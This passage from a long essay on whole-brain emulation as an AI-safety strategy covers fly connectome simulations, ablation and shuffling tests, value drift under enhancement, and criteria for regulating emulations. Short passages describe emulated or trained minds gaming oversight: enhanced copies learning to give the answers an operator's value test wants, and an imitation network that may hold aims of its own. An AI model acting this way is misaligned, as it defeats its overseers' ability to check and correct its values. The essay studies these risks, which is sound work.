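When *v* rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, *v* resets to −52 millivolts, and input has no effect on the neuron for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the neuron's targets after 1.8 milliseconds and changes each target's *g* by the matching entry in the matrix. With *w* at 0.275 millivolts, the equations imply that a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once or weaker inputs arrive in quick succession.

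Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the matrix contains synapse counts rather than measured strengths, and that it omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. It also leaves out hormones and other chemicals that change how circuits respond, as well as the rules by which synapses change during learning.

Some connections are missing from the map too. A startled fly jumps when a large neuron called the giant fibre activates a motor neuron in the thorax. In a living fly, the signal passes mainly through an electrical junction, which the map doesn't show. Minnick and colleagues found only 13 ordinary synapses between the giant fibres and these motor neurons, and the simulated motor neurons did not fire until the team added a stronger connection by hand.

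### What the wiring does by itself

Most of this work builds on a model of the fly's central brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons with the equations above. They took almost every parameter value from earlier research, adjusted only *w*, and did no training.

In a fruit fly brain model, stimulating the neurons that taste sugar activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 when the strengths were shuffled at random.

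A harder test was to predict what living flies would do. The team used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The 10 out of 11 is more impressive than the overall score of 101 out of 106, because always guessing "no" would have been right for 92.

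The model's failures match the gaps in the map. Activating neurons called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom neurons inhibit other neurons, and every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so there is nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through a chemical signal that the model doesn't include.

Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. With the same brain map and strong sugar stimulation, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, got about 90 spikes a second from MN9, while Minnick and colleagues got 1.9 from a map of another fly.

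For a short pathway from taste to movement, this is good evidence that the wiring drives the behaviour, because the model has no trained part that could produce it instead.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this brain model to a virtual body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

According to Eon Systems, the program updates the brain every 15 milliseconds and reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Some of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then turn the commands into leg movements. A separate trained network converts the view from the eyes into neural activity, but Eon calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what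 the fly does.

The brain model can therefore influence when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the controllers determine how it moves its legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the lifelike walking comes from the controllers. Eon's staff also used only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The company concedes that its fly doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

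The Transmitter reported that soon afterwards, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body and taught the combination to walk using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The worm has about 300 neurons and no legs. If a trained interface can make a fly's body walk realistically with a worm's nervous system, realistic walking is no evidence that a fly's brain is in control.

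### The complete male fly and the games

Shiu and colleagues could not follow most commands to the body because their map stopped at the brain. In September 2026, Google Research, the HHMI Janelia research campus and their partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) had described the map in a preprint a year earlier. The map has about 166,700 neurons, which belong to 11,710 types according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). With this map, a simulation can in principle run from the senses to the muscles.

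Within days, programmers had set up simulated flies to play video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covers versions of Doom and Super Mario 64. The developer of the Doom version, quoted in Gizmodo, stimulates sensory neurons with each frame of the game and converts neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program activates two dopamine neurons that would help a living fly learn to avoid something.

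Mineault looked for the source code behind such projects and concluded that most of those he could check don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said the fly was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It barely needed to see the blocks, because they always arrived in the same order.

Other projects train a flexible policy, a network that chooses actions, on top of the connectome. A flexible enough policy can learn to play from almost any signals that carry information about the game. Some developers instead train through the connectome, passing errors backwards and adjusting its connections until the output is right. The trained network keeps the layout of the fly's brain but may keep none of its original function. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in both cases.

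This is a criticism of what people infer from the demonstrations, and it doesn't show that the wiring contributes nothing. To find out whether the wiring matters, someone has to change it and see how the behaviour responds.

Muñoz Arias ran the male map and a similar female one in virtual bodies, adding designed controllers only where the wiring failed. Without these controllers, both models extended the proboscis for sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint. The leg reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. But neither model could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. A trained controller could fly the body, and activating a single descending neuron in the copied nervous system then turned it at about 400 degrees a second.

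### Comparing real and shuffled wiring

Most researchers test the wiring by swapping the targets of connections. Each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but gets mostly different partners. If the shuffled network performs as well as the original, the exact wiring probably wasn't needed.

Whether the wiring seems to matter depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two flies and compared each with 30 rewired versions. Many rewired networks produced stronger rhythms than the real ones, so anyone who measured only rhythm would have concluded that the wiring didn't matter.

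Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns. On a scale from 0 (no alternation) to 1 (perfect alternation), the real male network scored 0.31 and the best rewired one 0.14. In the other fly the scores were 0.17 and 0.08. In both real networks, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opposite, and none of the rewired networks had this pattern. The result depends on assuming that the transmitter glutamate inhibits these neurons. In earlier, shorter simulations that assumed the opposite, the real network lost its advantage over some of the rewired ones.

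*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar split in fly larvae. The number and strength of each neuron's connections account for the overall response, but only the exact wiring explains where particular inputs go.

The kind of shuffle also matters. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that searched for food, some with a compressed fly brain and others with shuffled versions of it. The shuffled brains were ahead by the end. Shuffling had sent more than 10% of the output from smell neurons directly to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring, and this shortcut was useful for finding food.

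Park then shuffled only the interior wiring, leaving the sensory and motor connections unchanged, and the average difference almost vanished. Adding the shortcut to the real wiring improved its score in all ten repetitions. Park had chosen the average score over the whole run as the main measure, which showed no difference, so the advantage built up late. But the experiment shows that shuffling can add an ability as well as destroy one.

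Trained networks give mixed results. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the layout of the male map but trained all 25.6 million connection strengths from random starting values. The network got 92.8% of unseen addition problems right, against 67.9% for rewired networks. On a small language task it scored 71%, while 20 rewired networks averaged 47% and none exceeded 59%.

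Something about the fly's layout apparently helps a network learn. The benefit may not come from any particular circuit, because rewiring also cut two-way connections from 30% of the total to about 0.5%. Cho and colleagues discarded the fly's synapse strengths and signs, so the ability to add came from training.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that a similar advantage largely disappeared in a fairer test. A model with the fly's visual wiring had seemed to learn faster than a random network, but both had started from values trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random values, the early advantage vanished. Popular AI mentions another study in which real fly wiring had no consistent advantage at hashing, which turns data into short codes.

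### A fly that follows smells

The most informative case is a virtual fly that walks towards smells. Minnick and colleagues built it from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, without training any part of it. It reached 95% of the smell sources in nine arenas, while a rewired version reached 18%. When they replayed the leg commands from earlier runs without sensory feedback, the fly reached only 2%. At first sight, these results suggest that the wiring produces the navigation.

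However, hand-written rules connect the network to the senses and legs. One compares the smell on the fly's left and right to set the direction of the turn. The brain contributes a single number, the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards the smell, or away from it if the number is negative. The valence comes from the mushroom body, which flies use to learn about smells. Rewiring reduced the valence from 1.41 to 0.11. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

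Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system to separate the effect of the rule from that of the wiring. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32. A fly walking at random reached 1.9.

| | Intact wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The intact fly did no better than one walking at random when the smell rule was switched off. With the rule on and the valence fixed, shuffling the brain made almost no difference. The wiring mattered because it produced a suitable valence, and the rule then steered the fly. The rebuilt fly was not an exact copy, since it found fewer sources than the original. But Minnick and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own version, where a fly with a fixed valence and no mushroom body reached every source in a simpler arena.

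Minnick and colleagues used a simulated dopamine signal to weaken some of the mushroom body's connections. The valence fell to −0.33, and none of 20 trained flies reached the smell. The designed rule did all the steering, but the valence, a single number from the brain, determined whether the fly approached or avoided the smell.

Flies that got the dopamine signal without any smell also avoided the smell later, so the avoidance was not the learned response to the smell that it appeared to be. This happened because most of the neurons involved fired whether or not a smell was present. The fly had to experience the smell and the dopamine signal together only after the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. A hybrid can therefore behave as expected for a different reason than the one assumed, even when its brain is influencing the choice.

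### An attribution test with invented scores

Suppose an emulated fly brain is connected to a trained controller, and random movement scores 10 on some task. All the scores here are invented.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Intact hybrid | 90 |
| Same hybrid with the brain's wiring shuffled | 40 |
| Trained controller alone, with a constant signal replacing the brain | 30 |

The intact hybrid beats the shuffled one by 50 points. If this holds across many shuffles, the hybrid relies on something about the real wiring. That wouldn't show that the wiring performs the task, since it might supply only one useful number. The gap could also arise because the shuffle silenced the brain or made it fire constantly. Muñoz Arias notes that with only five shuffles, the real network will fall outside their range by chance a third of the time. By the same reasoning, it would take 39 shuffles to reduce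 that to 5%.

The shuffled hybrid beats the controller alone by 10 points. Any large network of this kind seems to provide some benefit, perhaps because it briefly stores information. But shuffling can also create new routes, as it did in Park's experiment, so the 10-point gain doesn't necessarily measure anything the original brain contributed.

Removing the brain from the existing hybrid and running the controller alone lowers the score by 60 points. This doesn't show that the task requires a brain, because the controller learned to work with one. If engineers retrained the controller by itself and it scored 85, it would be only 5 points below the intact hybrid, and that is the difference that would matter to a firm deciding whether to keep paying for the brain.

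Retraining answers the firm's question about cost, but someone who wants to know what controls the existing system should leave the controller as it is.

These tests also leave out the brain's score without the trained controller, using a simple fixed link to the body. Let *H* be the score of the intact hybrid, *B* the brain without the controller, *T* the controller without the brain and *C* the score for random movement. The interaction between the parts is

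*I* = *H* − *B* − *T* + *C*.

- If *B* is 70, *I* is 0. The brain adds 60 points to random movement, the controller adds 20, and together they add 80.
- If *B* is 10, *I* is 60. Three quarters of the improvement appears only when both parts are present, so no experiment can assign it to one of them.

Shuffling and removal can't show whether the parts contribute separately or depend on each other, because the three scores in the table are the same in both cases.

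Parts can also duplicate each other. If the hybrid scores 90 and each part scores 85 by itself, removing either lowers the score by only 5 points. Either part could run the system alone, but a careless tester might conclude from the small drop that neither matters much.

The smell-following fly is an example of strong dependence, with a hand-written rule in place of the trained controller. The intact system reached 22.8 sources, the brain without the rule reached 1.9, and the rule without the mushroom body reached 2.7. If a system with neither does as well as random walking, at 1.9, the interaction accounts for 20.1 of the total improvement of 20.9, so there is no useful answer to what percentage of the navigation came from the brain. Muñoz Arias learned more by replacing the signal between the parts with a constant, which showed what the brain was contributing.

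Average scores can also hide the brain's effect on important decisions. A controller might make 99 of every 100 choices while the brain decides only whether to flee. Shuffling the brain would then barely change the average, even if the decision to flee mattered most. Testers need to compare particular decisions as well as overall performance.

### How far this applies to people

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but the role of learning may be a more important difference. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes more of what the mammalian cortex does. In Muñoz Arias's models, the feeding response survived when neurons exchanged partners with others of the same type. In a person, the differences between neurons of the same type may hold memories, so a human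 emulation could pass the equivalent of a fly test and still have lost much of what made it a copy of a particular person.

The fly experiments also have an unusually clear standard of success. Biologists know that MN9 should respond to sugar, and they can check the prediction in a living fly within seconds. No known neuron indicates whether someone is honest or cares about safety, and these traits may become apparent only over months. The fly results don't show whether a coupled system would preserve those qualities.

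Most fly models also keep their synapses fixed, while the engineer's synapses and her memory module adapt to each other. After a year, removing the module might leave her unable to work, and replacing her brain with a constant signal might make the module useless. Those results would show that the two depended on each other, but not which one was making the decisions.

Shuffling a person's entire brain would be a poor experiment. It would probably destroy almost every ability, so testers would learn very little from a large drop in performance, and the damaged copy might suffer. They could learn more by temporarily replacing the module's signals with simpler ones and comparing the engineer's decisions with those of an unmodified copy.

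The main lesson that carries over is that skilled behaviour is weak evidence about what controls a hybrid. This lesson doesn't depend on any special feature of flies, since a trained interface could make a six-legged body walk even when connected to a worm's nervous system. If the engineer's firm reports that her enhanced version designs excellent chips, that isn't enough to conclude that her own judgement still guides the work.

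A small emulated part can have a lot of control. The fly's mushroom body contributed one number, but its sign determined where the fly went because the designed rule always followed it. The engineer's one remaining region at stage E also contributes a single number, but the firm's system could override it every time.

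## Whether human values survive modification and added modules

Even if the emulated part of a hybrid stays in control, modification could change what it wants. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that Bostrom considers emulations safer partly because they inherit human values. But a copy that a firm has pruned, retrained and connected to new modules may not keep those values.

Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about, whether from modification, selection or experience. The chip engineer could become faster, gloomier or more forgetful and still refuse to approve an unsafe design. The emulation-first argument depends on whether she would still refuse. She might stop refusing even if nobody edits her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulation may be less moral than the original person simply because its surroundings and abilities are so different.

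### The case for robustness

Everyday life supports Eth's point that brains tolerate small errors. People lose neurons, drink coffee and sleep badly without their loyalties changing.

But Eth is writing about accidental errors in building an emulation. Enhancement is deliberate, and a firm keeps a modification because it has a noticeable effect. Brains also evolved to cope with ageing, minor injuries and changes of diet, but no brain has ever had to survive a change to every receptor of one type at once, which an operator could make.

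Eth accepts that every modification carries some risk of value drift, but he expects emulations to avoid changes that would make them agents they don't want to be. This seems right as far as it goes, since a woman who loves her children has a good reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to them. An emulation could also test a modification on a copy first.

This protection works only if the emulation is free to refuse, and competition may take that choice away. She also has to predict the change or notice it afterwards, and people whose brains have changed do not always notice.

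### Drugs, genes and lost sleep

Salamon's warning that edited brains can become inhuman fast was a single remark in a talk, and she didn't explain how it would happen. One possibility is that an edit disturbs the rules by which synapses change, which the 2026 memo identified as the weak point. The memo's examples include antidepressants, sedatives, a COMT gene variant that changes a single amino acid and measurably affects cognitive style, and lost sleep, which disrupts the protein synthesis that memories need. The memo argues that if such small changes alter a person, making someone much cleverer would alter them far more.

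The evidence that modification alters values is weaker than the evidence that it alters mood and memory. Most people who take antidepressants still love the same people and hold the same principles. Single-gene findings about thinking styles have often failed to replicate.

A better example comes from Parkinson's disease, which doctors treat with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine to help patients move. In some patients, these drugs are associated with gambling, overspending and hypersexuality (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*). The doctors want only to treat movement, but dopamine also affects what people find rewarding. An engineer who adjusted an emulation's dopamine system to make her work faster could easily change what she finds rewarding by mistake.

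### Damaged tissue

Brain injuries are the nearest human equivalent of pruning. Northwestern University's *Where does our political intensity come from?* (2025) describes a study of 124 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries and 35 combat veterans without such injuries. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps with reasoning and self-control, was associated with stronger political feelings, while damage to the amygdala, which processes emotion, was associated with weaker ones. The researchers found no brain network linked to being liberal or conservative.

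This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that an injury can change how strongly people hold their political values without changing which values they hold. However, the veterans described their earlier politics from memory, 40 to 45 years after the injury, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Shared Brain Circuit Drives Political Passion Across Ideologies*. Some of them might also have changed sides without their injuries sharing a common circuit. Intensity matters too. If the engineer still believes in safety but cares half as much about it, she may give in to a deadline she would once have resisted.

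Moral judgement can change in more specific ways. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reviews studies of patients with injuries to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients answer most moral questions as other people do. But when asked whether they would kill one person with their own hands to save several, they say yes more often and decide faster. They also tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect the person's intention.

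Damage to the hippocampus, the target of the memory prostheses described earlier, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage on both sides were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others. The result suggests that how people remember and imagine events affects what they consider right, so a memory module might change moral judgments even if the firm adding it considers it unrelated to ethics.

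People's answers to a dilemma may not predict their behaviour. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares the frontal patients' answers with their behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which cost them real money. This seemed the opposite of the cold calculation suggested by their answers to the dilemmas. A firm that tested its engineer only with hypothetical questions could misjudge how she had changed.

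### Added electrodes

Deep brain stimulation is closer to adding a module. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a small region, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and nearly all of the patient's brain stays in place. Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research and found very little evidence that the stimulation changes basic traits such as extraversion or agreeableness.

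The review is less reassuring about values. Wilt and colleagues place values in a separate layer of personality, alongside goals and moral attitudes, and few studies have examined that layer. Those studies mostly measured whether patients made progress towards their goals in work, leisure and social life. Many patients did, but this does not show whether the goals themselves changed. The review also found only one randomised trial that measured personality, and most studies were large enough to detect only strong effects.

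Several studies suggest that patients miss changes that other people see:

- In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients' own answers showed less persistence. Their relatives also reported that they thought less before acting, but on that point, as *Becoming more oneself?* notes, the patients rated themselves as unchanged.
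- In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patients' personalities before surgery. Afterwards the caregivers and clinicians gave significantly worse ratings, while the patients' ratings of themselves did not change significantly.
- Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 patients and their close relatives to look back on the changes since surgery. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the abstract) thought the patient had become less so.

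The relatives may be wrong, since caring for someone with Parkinson's disease is exhausting. The electrodes also may not be the cause. Scharfenort and colleagues surveyed 15 other patients who received their drug through a pump and had no electrodes, and 11 of those patients' relatives reported more emotional instability. Without an untreated group, nobody can separate the effects of treatment from those of the disease. Still, the disagreement is a problem for Eth's second argument, because an emulation can't object to a change in herself that she can't detect.

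Stimulation also differs from a coupled module in its signals and purpose. The electrodes deliver pulses to help someone move, and clinicians can usually correct emotional side effects by adjusting the settings. The engineer's module sends particular memories and suggestions. Her employer adjusts it until she produces better designs, so nobody will treat a shift in her priorities as a side effect if it raises her output.

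The injuries show that some brain regions matter for moral judgement, but not that a well-made addition would disturb those regions. People who receive brain stimulation can live with a crude added signal and remain recognisably themselves, but this doesn't show that they would after a year with a module that helps them decide. Neither group of patients received anything that made them much more capable than other people, so the human evidence is barely relevant to large enhancements.

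### Selecting for intelligence

An operator could make emulations smarter without understanding how brains work. She would make many copies of one emulation, change each at random, test how well they reason, keep the best and repeat. People discussing uploading online often worry that this would shift the emulations' values, because nobody would know what else had changed in the copies that were kept.

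Suppose she makes 100 copies in each generation and keeps the best reasoner. If kindness is unrelated to reasoning, the winner's kindness moves randomly up or down by about one standard deviation (the typical spread among the copies) per generation. After 20 generations, it will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations from where it started. If the two have a slight negative correlation of −0.1, kindness also falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation per generation, or five standard deviations over the 20 generations.

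These conditions are invented, but they show that the operator can shift values a long way without selecting against them. In practice the drift would probably be for the worse, because most random changes to a working brain do harm and the operator's tests would screen out only those that harm reasoning.

She could also test the copies' values, discard the 50 whose values had moved furthest from the original's, and keep the best reasoner among the rest. This would greatly reduce the risk, and it would lower the expected gain in reasoning per generation by only about 10% if reasoning ability were unrelated to how far values had moved. But it only works if the test measures what the copies care about, and cleverer copies may get better at giving the answers the operator wants.

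People who worry about this have suggested two other precautions. The operator could wait a long time between generations so that the improved minds could work out how to reduce further drift. Or she could stop once the emulations were somewhat cleverer than humans and ask them to work on safe de novo AI instead. Either precaution would require everyone else with the technology to be equally patient. The process also produces many damaged copies, so the people willing to run it on themselves may be less cautious than average.

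### Why gradual replacement is a different case

An argument by Chalmers might seem to show that a long series of small changes is harmless. He imagines a man named Dave, whose brain technicians replace with silicon circuits, 1% every month. Each circuit responds to its inputs exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left.

Chalmers argues that Dave survives the gradual replacement of his brain with silicon. It's hard to believe that replacing 1% of his brain turns him into someone else, so Dave after one month is Dave, Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on. If *a* is identical to *b*, and *b* to *c*, then *a* is identical to *c*, so the fully silicon Dave is the original Dave.

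One reply is that this resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where no single grain makes the difference but eventually there is no heap. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and Dave gradually fades away. Chalmers considers this possible but finds it more plausible that Dave survives, because otherwise the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too.

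Even if Chalmers is right about Dave, his argument provides little evidence about whether the engineer's values would survive enhancement. Dave keeps his values because each new part does the same job as the one it replaces, whereas the engineer's employer adds parts because they do something different. Distillation is closer to Dave's case, since it aims to copy what a region does, but the firm's replacements only have to pass a test lasting a few minutes.

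The logic of personal identity also doesn't carry over to values. If each modification in a series leaves someone the same person, they are still that person at the end. But modifications that each leave their values nearly the same can add up to a large change, just as every house in a street can be almost the same colour as the one next door while the first is white and the last is black.

Chalmers briefly discusses gradual enhancement, and thinks it reasonable to hold that the original person survives if each stage has enough psychological continuity with the one before. But the engineer could survive every upgrade and still lose the values that made her worth copying. A pacifist who slowly comes to love war over 40 years is still the same person, but nobody should trust him with an army because of what he believed at 20.

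### How small changes add up

Suppose a test measures how strongly the engineer cares about safety, on a scale where 100% is the distance between her original level of concern and none at all. Her employer upgrades her 100 times, and each version differs from the last by at most 1%. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between versions *i* and *j*, then

*d*(0, 100) ≤ *d*(0, 1) + *d*(1, 2) + … + *d*(99, 100) ≤ 100 × 1% = 100%.

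In the worst case, every change lowers her concern until it disappears. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel, and the typical net change grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps of 1%, it is about √100 × 1% = 10%.

The last column of the table covers an intermediate case, where a tenth of each step always points the same way and the rest is random.

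| Number of upgrades | All in one direction | Independent and random | Random with a slight bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 14% |
| 400 | 100% (the maximum) | 20% | 45% |

A slight bias in each upgrade barely affects the total change in values after 25 upgrades but more than doubles it after 400, because the bias adds up in proportion to the number of upgrades, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number.

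The 10% figure also depends on what the test measures. Suppose it counts how many yes-or-no decisions differ, and each upgrade reverses a random 1% of them. A reversed decision changes back only if a later upgrade reverses it again. After 100 upgrades, about 43% of her decisions would differ from the original's.

A bias is likely because the same employer chooses every upgrade for the same purpose. If slightly less caution helps her finish one chip sooner, it will probably help with the next one too. Technical errors can also all go in the same direction. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, gives the example of an emulation in which every synapse releases slightly more serotonin than it should. The error at any one synapse could look like harmless noise, but together the errors might turn the person into a psychopath. Errors in both directions would mostly have cancelled out.

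### Comparing each version with the original

If the firm compares each version only with its predecessor and accepts any difference up to 1%, it will approve all 100 upgrades, even if they remove her concern for safety altogether. If it compares each version with the original and allows a total difference of 5%, it will reject the sixth upgrade in the worst case, and in the random case it will typically have to stop after about 25 upgrades.

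Comparing with the original also works better when the test is imprecise. Suppose each comparison has a typical error of two percentage points. The firm then can't reliably detect a 1% change between one version and the next. If it adds up 100 of those comparisons, the independent errors grow to about 20 points, whereas a direct comparison between version 100 and the original has an error of only two.

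Emulation makes this unusually practical, because the firm can store the original. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers a similar use of preserved minds, which people could consult about later choices instead of relying on values that each generation passes on imperfectly.

Shulman goes further in a 2010 paper on teams of copied emulations, suggesting that a firm thoroughly test a saved copy, including in staged situations, and let its duplicates work only briefly. A fresh copy of the same saved state would then replace each duplicate, "preventing ideological drift", as quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*. This deals with drift from experience because no copy works long enough to change much. But it discards whatever the workers have learned, and it does nothing about value changes caused by an upgrade that the firm builds into the saved state.

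Since people may not notice their own changes, the modified engineer shouldn't be the only judge of whether her values have survived. The firm could put both versions in the same realistic situation and ask the original what she thinks of any difference. To separate the module's effect from that of an eventful year, it would also need a copy that had lived through the same year without the module, which would be very expensive at the memo's prices.

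A difference from the original is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months afterwards. Stimulation made some patients more like the people they had been before the illness, so comparing them with how they were the day before surgery would have counted recovery as drift. The engineer might also come to care, for good reasons, about something the original had never considered.

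The original can judge such a change only if she understands it. After a few upgrades, the enhanced engineer could probably still explain her reasons to the original. After a hundred, she might be choosing between designs that the original couldn't understand, so the original's approval would mean very little.

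## Whether the boundary can be stated and checked

A government that accepted the emulation-first argument would need a rule such as "emulations may not yet build de novo AI". Firms would have to be able to tell whether they were breaking the rule, and inspectors would have to be able to check.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that AI systems cause a series of disasters in the 2030s and governments respond by banning anything more advanced than the leading language model of 2030. In 2080 a company sets out to emulate a human brain. Its work is legal because the ban relies on benchmarks and nothing the company has built so far scores above the limit. A capability limit therefore gives no warning of a new kind of mind until that mind exceeds the limit.

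A ban on emulations building de novo AI instead restricts what kind of system they may build. The engineer's memory module is de novo AI, so an emulation who trained it would break the rule at stage B, as would one who trained a spam filter. If lawmakers exempted small components, the firm could keep enlarging an exempt module until it did most of the engineer's thinking. To close that loophole, lawmakers would need to define when a modified emulation stops being an emulation.

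### Five criteria

A system might still count as an emulation if it meets one of these conditions:

1. **Origin:** most of its working parts came from one person's brain.
2. **Share:** most of its computation goes on emulated neurons.
3. **Fidelity:** it matches the scanned brain to within a set margin.
4. **Goals:** what it tries to achieve comes from the scanned person.
5. **Overruling:** the emulated part can block anything the designed part does, and the designed part can't block or rewrite the emulated part.

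Origin is the easiest to document, since a firm can keep records of what it scanned and what it added. It is also a large part of why people trust emulations. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from an AI safety company, notes that an emulation is a black box, which people trust because they trust the process that made it.

But copying and training overlap. At stage D, the firm replaces the engineer's visual areas with a network trained on recordings of those areas, and it isn't obvious whether that network came from her brain. Even a faithful emulation requires some training. Zanichelli and colleagues describe fitting the properties of simulated neurons to recordings with gradient descent, the method that AI developers use. Another difficulty arises in Bradley and Saad's story, where a company builds an emulation called Emma from averages of thousands of people's scans,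 so she comes from human brains but not from any particular person's.

Counting chips would give an inspector a misleading measure of the emulated share. By the 2026 memo's figures, the one emulated region left at stage E needs about 200 chips. If the designed system around it runs on 20, then 91% of the hardware is running emulated neurons, even though they only supply a score that the system can ignore. Counting arithmetic operations would be just as misleading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive can reduce the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. Rewriting the simulator that way could turn a large emulated share into a small one without changing what the system thinks.

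*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person scanned. This includes weaknesses, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. By this measure, curing the emulation's dyslexia would make it less of an emulation, which seems right as a description but is a poor reason to ban the cure. Lawmakers would also have to specify whose brain the system must match. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) uses "fidelity" for how well brain-inspired software agrees with reference data about brains in general, so software that copies nobody could score well.

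Goals and overruling are closer to the loss of control that people fear, but both are hard to observe. An emulated accountant who files a client's tax return pursues the client's goal, but only as any employee does. The engineer's module is more worrying because it can change what she cares about without her consent.

An inspector could test whether the module overrules the emulated neurons by setting up a case where the two favour different options and seeing which option is chosen. This test would miss a module that controls which options the emulated person considers. If the module brings three designs to mind out of fifty possible ones, she can reject any of the three but will still never choose one that the module left out.

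### An imitator and a mind that copies no brain

Some proposed systems are hard to classify even though nobody modifies an emulation to make them. The 2025 online proposal for aligning AI through uploading would train a network to imitate one person without scanning her brain's wiring. The trainer records her actions, along with detailed data from her brain and body, and trains the network to predict her next action. At first the recordings are so recent that the network could simply detect a choice she has already made. The trainer then supplies older and older recordings, so the network has to do more of the thinking itself.

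If this worked, the network might have her goals and behave as she would without containing any emulated neurons. It would differ from a model trained on her diary mainly in how much information it had about her brain, and there is no obvious amount at which an imitation becomes a copy.

Yudkowsky objects that a network trained to predict a person may be less like her than like a very clever actress playing her. To predict well, it must judge how likely she is to do each of many things, which can be harder than doing one of them. It might therefore need to be more intelligent than she is, and it might have aims of its own. The proposal's reply is that good brain data make her next action nearly certain, so predicting her is no harder than being her. This reply seems weakest late in training, when the recordings are old and her next action is uncertain again.

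Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation would copy human reasoning rather than neurons. The system should be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons that people are. Its builders would keep track of every component that nobody understands, use as few of them as possible, and keep the system's abilities within roughly the human range. Conjecture's proposed test is that replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. The company has withheld most of the technical details, so the proposal is more a specification than a design.

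Despite its name, Cognitive Emulation is de novo AI. Conjecture wants people to trust it because they can understand it, whereas they would have to trust an ordinary emulation because of its origin. A ban based on origin would therefore allow the pruned engineer and her module at stage C, which nobody understands, and forbid Cognitive Emulation even if it worked as intended.

### Where the criteria disagree

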